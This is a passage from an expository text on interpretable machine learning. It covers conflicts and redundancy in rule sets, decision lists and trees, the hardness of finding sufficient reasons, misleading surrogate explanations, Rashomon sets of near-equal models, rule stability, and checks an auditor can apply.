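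Yu and colleagues write that when a rule in a set fires, no other explanation is necessary. This is true only if the rule doesn't conflict with another. In the lender's draft policy, a borrower with a settled job satisfies "if J, repay" but may still be refused.

Siala and colleagues prove two results for rules whose conditions each fix a feature to one value, as yes/no conditions do. If a rule has no conflicting overlap, its conditions guarantee the prediction. If the whole set has no conflicts and the rule has no redundant conditions, none of its conditions can be dropped without losing that guarantee, so the rule that fires is itself a sufficient reason.

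The second result needs one more assumption, because its proof leaves out the default rule. Suppose a set contains "if J and I, repay" and "if M and not J, default", and predicts "repay" when neither rule applies. It has no conflicts, and neither rule has a redundant condition by the test above. But the set predicts "repay" for everyone with a settled job, because the only rule that predicts "default" requires "not J". High income is unnecessary, so "J and I" is not a sufficient reason. The result holds if the default rule can never apply, or if it predicts a different class from the rule that fired. The four shortened loan rules meet the first condition because they leave no gaps.

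When the default rule applies, it has no conditions to cite, so the explanation has to include at least one failed condition from every rule for another class.

### Why decision lists are harder

In a decision list, the rule that fires may leave out conditions needed to guarantee the prediction, or include unnecessary ones. In the earlier list "if M, J and I, repay; else if M, default; else repay", the second rule's only condition, M, doesn't guarantee a prediction of default. For the borrower with a missed payment, a settled job and a low income, a sufficient reason must also include the low income.

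For a borrower with a settled job, a high income and a missed payment, the first rule applies, but its missed-payment condition is redundant because the last line would accept the same borrower without a missed payment. To spot this, the reader has to look at the rules below the one that applied as well as those above it.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a method that people could apply by hand. It starts with the conditions of the rule that fired, then adds one failed condition from each earlier rule that predicts a different class. The result always guarantees the prediction, but it may contain unnecessary facts, as it does for the borrower with all three features.

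Even this simple method gives shorter explanations than those Yu and colleagues assumed when they compared lists with sets. They counted every condition in every earlier rule, although one failed condition is enough to show that a rule doesn't apply. Their results for perfect models therefore probably exaggerate the advantage of sets.

No efficient method can find a sufficient reason for every decision list unless P = NP. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved this, and their 2023 paper builds on it. One can see why by turning a SAT problem into a lending policy:

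1. A SAT formula is a series of requirements such as "M or J", all of which must hold.
2. Turn each requirement into a rule that refuses anyone who violates it, such as "if not M and not J, refuse". End the list with "else accept".
3. The list accepts somebody only if some combination of values meets every requirement, that is, if the formula can be true.
4. Now take any refused applicant and find a sufficient reason. If the list refuses everyone, the reason is empty, because no fact about the applicant matters. If the list accepts anyone at all, the reason can't be empty.

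A fast method for finding sufficient reasons would therefore solve SAT quickly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to an applicant's features would alter a list's prediction. Working out what an applicant would have to change may therefore be harder than the short rules suggest.

Rule sets are not easier in general. The list in this argument has rules for only one class and a default, so it is also a rule set in the narrow sense, and the 2021 paper proves a similar hardness result for sets. But a computer can do the hard computation for a set once, before anyone reads it, by removing conflicts, gaps and redundant conditions. Doing the same for a list usually means turning it into a set, which can make it much longer.

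### Conflicts in learned rule sets

Siala and colleagues ran their checks on rule sets from two widely used tools, with a limit of one hour per set. The tools were Orange, a general toolkit for data analysis, and Boomer, which applies boosting to rules instead of trees.

| | Orange | Boomer |
|---|---|---|
| Sets checked within the hour | 115 of 127 | 164 of 180 |
| Average number of rules | 175 | 97 |
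| Conflicting share of rule pairs with different predictions | 50% | 99% |
| Sets with at least one redundant rule | 16 | 42 |

These shares are percentages of rule pairs, so they don't measure how many people the conflicts affect. The lender's draft policy has only one pair with different predictions, and that pair conflicts, so its share would be 100% even though the conflict affects only 8 of the 100 loans. Short rules like Orange's, which had an average of 2.3 conditions, also produce many conflicts, because two rules that test unrelated features nearly always overlap somewhere. Some of these conflicts may involve combinations of features that no real person has.

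A reader of a typical Orange rule set can't assume that a rule matching a case determines the predicted class. To be certain, the reader would have to compare the rule with every rule for the other class or know how the software breaks ties.

### Redundancy in decision trees

Decision trees have no conflicts or gaps, but they often have redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues compared scikit-learn, which builds trees greedily, with Interpretable AI, a product that searches for optimal trees. The table shows how many trees had each kind of redundancy and, in brackets, the average share of redundant conditions in those trees.

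| Trees | Checked | Average number of rules | Local redundancy | Global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, predicting classes | 175 | 35 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| Interpretable AI, predicting classes | 177 | 17 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| scikit-learn, predicting numbers | 20 | 70 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| Interpretable AI, predicting numbers | 28 | 56 | 25 (15%) | 2 (under 1%) |

Every greedy classification tree that finished within the hour contained conditions that other rules made unnecessary. Optimised trees had fewer such conditions, but they were also about half the size, partly because the greedy trees were allowed to grow deeper. This global redundancy was rare in trees that predict numbers because it occurs only when several rules make the same prediction.

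Izza and colleagues prove that even a tree of the smallest possible size can have paths that test many more features than are needed to guarantee the prediction. In some trees, a path tests every feature although one is enough. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that at least 10 of the 19 tests on one path to a positive diagnosis are redundant. A doctor who reads the whole path may spend time on symptoms that made no difference to the diagnosis.

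For trees, a program can remove this redundancy quickly, even in the worst case. It drops one value at a time and checks that every path to a different class still contradicts at least one remaining value. This is easy because each path includes all its conditions explicitly, with none implied by an "else".

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how much a program could cut from decision list explanations that a person might write by hand. On the dataset with the most redundancy, about half the conditions in an average explanation were unnecessary. This may overstate the problem for careful readers, because the explanations in the experiment included a failed condition from every earlier rule. Their own method for writing explanations by hand leaves out conditions from earlier rules that predict the same class.

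### Conflicts between anchors

The same check can reveal faults in explanations of a black box. An anchor is a local explanation in the form of a rule, such as "if M and not J, the model predicts default". *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) looks for the shortest rule whose precision, estimated by sampling, is above a chosen level. Precision is measured against the black box's predictions, not the true classes, and it can be below 100%, so an anchor may have exceptions.

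If two anchors for the same black box predict different classes for a possible case that both cover, at least one of them must be wrong about it. Finding such a pair therefore proves that an anchor has an exception, without running the black box again. Siala and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with four kinds of model and three datasets, on income, reoffending and loans, and found conflicts between anchors in all 12 combinations. The share of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the reoffending data, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on the loan data. For a neural network on the income data, there were 3,212 conflicts among 597 anchors.

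They suggest that more accurate models have more consistent anchors. The evidence is mixed, since on the loan data logistic regression had the highest share of conflicts but the second-highest test accuracy of the four models.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with precision below 100% can be completely uninformative if the black box could be a decision tree of any depth, because the model could do almost anything within the exceptions. Anchors are informative if their precision is 100% or if the tree's depth has a known limit. An auditor who collects anchors to describe a whole model should therefore check them for conflicts and treat each one as a tendency rather than a guarantee.

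### What this means for short rules

The hardness results describe the worst case as lists grow, so they are a weak objection to a list of five short rules. If each rule has two conditions, all five can fail in at most 2⁵ = 32 ways, few enough to check by hand. With 20 rules of three conditions each, the limit is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. In a 2025 extension of their earlier work, Ordyniak and colleagues find efficient methods for these problems when certain quantities, such as the number of rules, are small.

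Computers can also handle much longer lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 lists of 6 to 2,055 rules, and for each list a SAT solver found every sufficient reason for every case in the dataset within half an hour. The hardness is therefore mainly a problem for people who want to explain a long list without software.

The experiments provide little evidence about the short lists that advocates of readable models recommend, and none of the figures measures how often a set of ten rules, learned for people to read, contains a conflict. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out methods such as CORELS, partly because lists with a couple of rules were too simple to be interesting for their purpose. Orange produced 175 rules, which few people would try to read. Boomer combines overlapping rules to gain accuracy, as Siala and colleagues acknowledge, so its 99% figure results from its design and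 not from a defect in its learning.

Even short rule sets need checking. The lender's draft had two rules with three conditions in total, and the rules conflicted. Students in the 2016 experiment also misread short lists, so people may overlook a case even when there are few. Checking ten rules takes at most a few dozen small formulas, and the lender can correct any faults before publishing the policy.

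If a list is too long to check by hand, the lender could use a solver to compute a sufficient reason for each refusal and give it to the borrower. The borrower would then depend on software for the explanation, as with a black box. But unlike a surrogate's rule, the reason would be guaranteed to hold for the model that made the decision, and anyone with a copy of the list could verify it.

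## Checking what accurate rules can hide

Rules can have no contradictions, gaps or redundant conditions and still mislead people about the model they describe. Checks for these flaws compare the rules with each other, and fidelity measures how closely the rules' outputs match the black box's, so neither shows which features the black box uses.

### Features that substitute for each other

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate can match a black box on every case without including any feature that the black box uses. Their example has two numerical features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data. Users expect a model to consider x₁ and want it to ignore x₂. The black box predicts the positive class when x₂ is at least 0, and the surrogate does so when x₁ is at least 0. The surrogate therefore has 100% fidelity but doesn't show users that the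 black box relies entirely on the feature they want it to ignore.

Features in real records rarely match so exactly. A second theorem covers cases where other features can nearly reconstruct the prohibited one. It says that some set of rules without the prohibited feature disagrees with the black box on at most

d + 2r + a

of cases. Here d is the disagreement for the best rules that may use any feature, r is the disagreement between the black box and the best model without the prohibited feature, and a is the extra disagreement from keeping that feature out of the rules that describe this second model. (The paper's definition of a has the subtraction the wrong way round, but the proof works once one reverses it.) If d and r are 1% and a is 0.5%, some acceptable-looking rules have a fidelity of at least 96.5%.

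Suppose 100 people apply for loans, and half belong to a minority group that lives mostly in the south of the city. The table compares a model that refuses applicants from the minority group with one that refuses applicants from the south.

| Applicants | Number | Group-based model | Area-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group, south | 47 | refuse | refuse |
| In the group, north | 3 | refuse | accept |
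| Not in the group, south | 2 | accept | refuse |
| Not in the group, north | 48 | accept | accept |

If the lender secretly uses the group-based model, the surrogate "if south, refuse; else accept" has a fidelity of 95%. Anyone who applies it to these 100 people will find that it refuses 94% of the group and 4% of the others, but it hides that the lender's reason is group membership. A refused member of the group who moves north because of this rule will still not get a loan.

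### The study of trust in a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such surrogates affect trust. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the US. They began by asking 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict who would flee or reoffend. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender. The features they most wanted to include were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

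The researchers' model instead used race and gender and ignored both of the expected features. It was a readable two-level rule set, so some students could see its real rules while others saw only a surrogate. Each of 41 students saw one randomly chosen description and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
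| The real rules, with race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the expected features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the expected features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1% is one person out of 11. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people and could easily be chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the real rules and the two surrogates that left out race and gender. The students also wrote mainly about whether race and gender appeared when they gave their reasons. A warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, did not prevent the effect.

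Six other students could use MUSE, which lets users choose how to group cases, to ask how predictions varied by race or gender. Only one of them trusted the model. The result is promising, but six people are too few to show how reliably asking such questions protects users.

A surrogate can also name a prohibited feature that the model doesn't use. In the loan example, "if in the group, refuse" describes the area-based model with 95% fidelity. A reader might therefore accuse the lender of using group membership when it uses only addresses. If a surrogate names a prohibited feature, that is a reason to investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

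### Why a rule is not a causal claim

Whether the "if" condition in a rule causes the outcome, as the wording can suggest, depends on how the rule is used. When a lender uses a decision list to make its decisions, the rules determine what causes a refusal. A borrower with a missed payment, a settled job and a low income would get a loan if the income were high. A surrogate with the same rules can't guarantee this, because the black box it approximates may respond to something that usually accompanies a high income.

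The rules do not show what would make the borrower repay in either case. Suppose illness causes people to miss payments, lose their jobs and eventually default. "Missed payment and no settled job" would then predict default well. But a lender that found jobs for these borrowers might prevent few defaults, because the borrowers would still be ill. To learn whether a job helps, the lender would need an experiment or good reasons to think that the borrowers it compares differ only in their jobs.

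### Many different rules fit about equally well

Learning the rules directly from outcomes avoids copying a black box, but the learner may still have to choose between very different models of similar accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such models can disagree about individual cases, or make identical predictions but assign conflicting importance to the features.

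Hara and Ishihata (2018), in *Approximate and Exact Enumeration of Rule Models*, developed an early method for listing the alternatives. It finds the best model, then forbids each of that model's combinations of conditions in turn and searches again. On mushroom data, it found four different rule sets that each covered every poisonous mushroom in the training data. This score does not count edible mushrooms that the rules wrongly cover, a weakness that Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) point out in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*. The ranking on the training data was also a poor guide to which set to use, because some lower-ranked sets were more accurate on new mushrooms than the top-ranked ones.

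*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* adapted CORELS to find every list within a chosen margin of the best. CORELS discards a prefix that can't beat the best list, while the new method keeps it if it could still lead to a list within the margin. The paper compares these two lists for predicting reoffending on the COMPAS data:

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| First rule for "will reoffend" | juvenile felonies and a current felony charge | male with juvenile crimes |
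| Second rule for "will reoffend" | no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three prior offences | aged 18–20 with no prior offences |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Difference between racial groups in the share predicted to reoffend | 8.3 points | 5.2 points |
| The same difference among people who did reoffend | 6.1 points | 4.2 points |

The two lists disagree about 32.5% of people. Given their accuracies, the first list must classify roughly 52% of those people correctly, which is barely better than chance. Neither list is among the most accurate, though, as the best one classified 65.2% of the training cases correctly.

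Lists closer to the best give better evidence of the problem. Switching from the best list to another that was at most one percentage point less accurate could change the predictions for 11% of people. For 29% of people, at least one list within that margin disagreed with the best list. A defendant in this 29% could reasonably ask why the court uses one list and not another.

The paper's largest number, 23,354 "good" lists, is less informative because it counts every list within 15 points of the best list's accuracy. Always predicting "will not reoffend" is only 10 points less accurate than the best list, so the count includes lists that are less accurate than this trivial rule. The count covers about 70% of the roughly 33,000 lists the search allowed.

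A fairer list could also be much less accurate. Among lists within 1 percentage point of the best accuracy, the smallest gap between racial groups in the share predicted to reoffend was about 10 points. Reducing that gap to 2 points required considering lists up to 7 points below the best accuracy. Other data or longer lists may allow more improvement, since this search allowed only two rules and a default.

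Ciaperoni and colleagues found that rule sets for the same task also varied widely in fairness by race and gender. The accuracy of these sets ranged from 56% to 65%, so "near-equal" again overstates their similarity. In a separate test with 1,409 rule sets, a random tenth was enough to estimate the typical and largest differences between men and women on four measures of fairness. The sample was less reliable for the smallest differences, which matter most to someone looking for the fairest model.

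### Choosing among near-equal models

Hara and Ishihata left open how a user should choose from a long list of models. If the user can state a second aim, such as fairness, a computer can score every model on it. Equally accurate models can also differ in privacy and causal soundness, according to *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025).

This requires finding the models first. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for small decision trees. For each feature that a tree could test next, the program quickly builds good subtrees below the test. It discards the test if the result has too many errors and leaves, and otherwise explores further. The quick subtrees may not be the best possible, so the program can miss some models, but in experiments it usually found nearly all of them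 and was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The paper also proves that, with small changes, the program finds every near-best rule list with one condition per rule, for given features and a maximum length.

Other kinds of rule models are harder to enumerate in full. Jabbar Zare and colleagues note that existing methods for rule lists and rule sets slow down as the margin, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length grows. For falling rule lists, *Falling Trees* uses a baseline that builds lists from randomly drawn rules and keeps those that come within a margin of a good one.

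A choice of models also makes it possible to pick one for the story it tells. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, study this practice, known as "x-hacking". A lender could, for example, publish the one near-equal model that doesn't rely on a controversial feature. They measure the risk as

1 − largest share of near-equal models that have the same feature among their k most important.

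A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature is among the top k in only 40% of the models. In a comparison of AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train and select models automatically, H2O's users were more exposed across 28 datasets. Memory problems limited H2O to 20 models, which complicates the comparison.

An analyst may still be able to manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy when the score is 0, although Woźnica and colleagues interpret that score as meaning that nobody can. Suppose every model ranks prior offences among its top three features, but only half also rank race there. The score is 0, yet an analyst can choose a model that seems to make little use of race.

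### How much rules change when the data change

A rule that appears only because of a few cases in the training data is weak evidence of a general pattern. Researchers test for this by learning rules from several versions of the data and comparing the results. A common measure is the Dice–Sørensen coefficient:

2 × (rules in both models) / (rules in the first + rules in the second).

This measure is 1 if the models have exactly the same rules and 0 if they share none. It compares the text of the rules, so it can mislead readers about their predictions. "If M and not J, default; else if M and not I, default; else repay" and "if J and I, repay; else if M, default; else repay" share only the final "else repay", but they make the same prediction for every borrower. Swapping the first two rules of the second list changes the decision for 12 of the 100 borrowers, although the rules are still the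 same.

*SIRUS* (2019) reports the average share of rules that two models had in common when each learned from nine tenths of the same dataset. Any two training sets shared eight ninths of their cases, so the data differed little between models. The table gives averages over 19 datasets (18 for Bayesian rule lists) and the results for one of them, German credit.

| Method | Average rules in common | Range | German credit: rules in common | German credit: AUC |
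|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 32% | 9–69% | 24% | 0.77 |
| RIPPER | 34% | 4–84% | 22% | 0.62 |
| CART, a greedy tree learner | 51% | 21–100% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Bayesian rule lists | 66% | 19–94% | 41% | 0.67 |
| SIRUS | 73% | 55–87% | 66% | 0.75 |

Short models could be unstable. On the credit data, RIPPER produced an average of three rules, but two of its models shared less than a quarter of their rules. SIRUS was more stable because it builds many trees from random samples and keeps the rules that occur most often. Its models for the credit data had about 20 rules.

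Before measuring stability, the researchers limited each numerical feature to ten ranges, which raised all these figures for every method. If a tree can split income anywhere, one sample may give a cut-off of 41,250 and another 41,300, and these count as different rules. The researchers prove that for continuous features and independent samples, the share of identical rules from ordinary tree-based methods is zero.

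This may partly explain why a 2026 study conflicts with the table above, where RuleFit was the least stable method. On six datasets, Murali Krishnan and Hougen found that RuleFit and their own method were the most stable, while decision trees and random forests shared almost no rules between runs. A stability figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers treated numerical features and which rules they counted as the same.

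More stable rule sets can also be less accurate. Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, learned nine rules from each of five random splits of a dataset about a galaxy. No RuleFit rule appeared in all five models, although the models explained 85% of the variation in new data. SIRUS had two rules that appeared in all five but explained only 74%. MOSS, which looks for the most accurate set of rules whose combined frequency across resamples is above a chosen minimum, had four and explained 83%. In tests on about 30 datasets, a version of MOSS that favoured stability was almost three times as stable as FIRE, an accurate alternative, and explained 2% less of the variation. All these tasks involved predicting numbers, so the trade-off may differ for classifiers.

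The loan list could easily lose its second rule if the data were resampled. At λ = 0.01, the rule is worth including because, among the eight borrowers it decides, two more defaulted than repaid. If the lender draws 100 loans at random from its records, allowing repeats, that difference will be smaller than two in about 43% of samples, and the rule will no longer remove enough errors to justify its penalty.

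### Four checks and what they can miss

An auditor who can run the black box can test whether it uses a feature by changing that feature and keeping the others fixed. In the example with the minority group, where fidelity barely distinguishes the two models, changing group membership reverses all 100 decisions of the group-based model and none of the area-based model's.

Changing only a person's group membership and checking whether the decision changes misses discrimination through substitutes. The area-based model passes this test although it refuses 94% of the group. The test can also understate a model's use of a feature when a substitute produces the same result. Suppose a model refuses anyone who belongs to the group or lives in the south. Changing group membership for the group's 50 members reverses only three refusals, because the other 47 live in the south. The auditor should therefore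 change suspected substitutes together with the feature. Some changes create impossible people, such as a pregnant man, and the model's decisions about them may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

**The second check compares groups defined by the feature.** The auditor can ask for separate rules for each group, as MUSE allows, or compare refusal rates. This reveals the area-based model's effect on the minority, which the first check misses. It doesn't show whether the model uses group membership or a substitute for it, so the two checks work best together.

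Comparing one feature at a time can hide differences between combinations of features. A model that refuses men from one group and women from another can have equal refusal rates for both groups and both genders. The auditor also has to know which features to compare, and the records have to contain them. Separate rules for a very small group may reflect only a few people.

Reporting several good models helps show where they disagree. If rule lists with nearly equal accuracy disagree about a borrower, the lender can send that case to a person or explain why it chose one list. Publishing the range of models also makes it harder to choose one because its explanation is appealing. For a black box, an auditor can fit several surrogates with similar fidelity. If one has a rule about group membership and another has a rule about the south, the auditor knows which features to test.

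The range depends on the margin, the candidate rules and the kind of model, so a narrow search can make the chosen model look like the only reasonable one. A sample of the models may miss the fairest ones, and a long list of models may overwhelm readers. The models can also agree and still be wrong, because they can all learn the same fault from the data.

**Relearning the rules from resampled data** shows which rules depend on a few cases, and the user can report how often each rule reappears. The user should also compare the models' predictions, because the text of the rules can change while the decisions stay the same.

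Resampling is a poor way to find all the alternatives. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that some models that perform almost as well as the best one may never become the best when the data change slightly. Heile and colleagues report that two earlier studies listed every near-equal tree and found that resampling missed many of them.

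A rule can also reappear in every resample and still be dangerous to act on. The asthma rule would probably have reappeared, because asthmatic patients in the records were consistently less likely to die.
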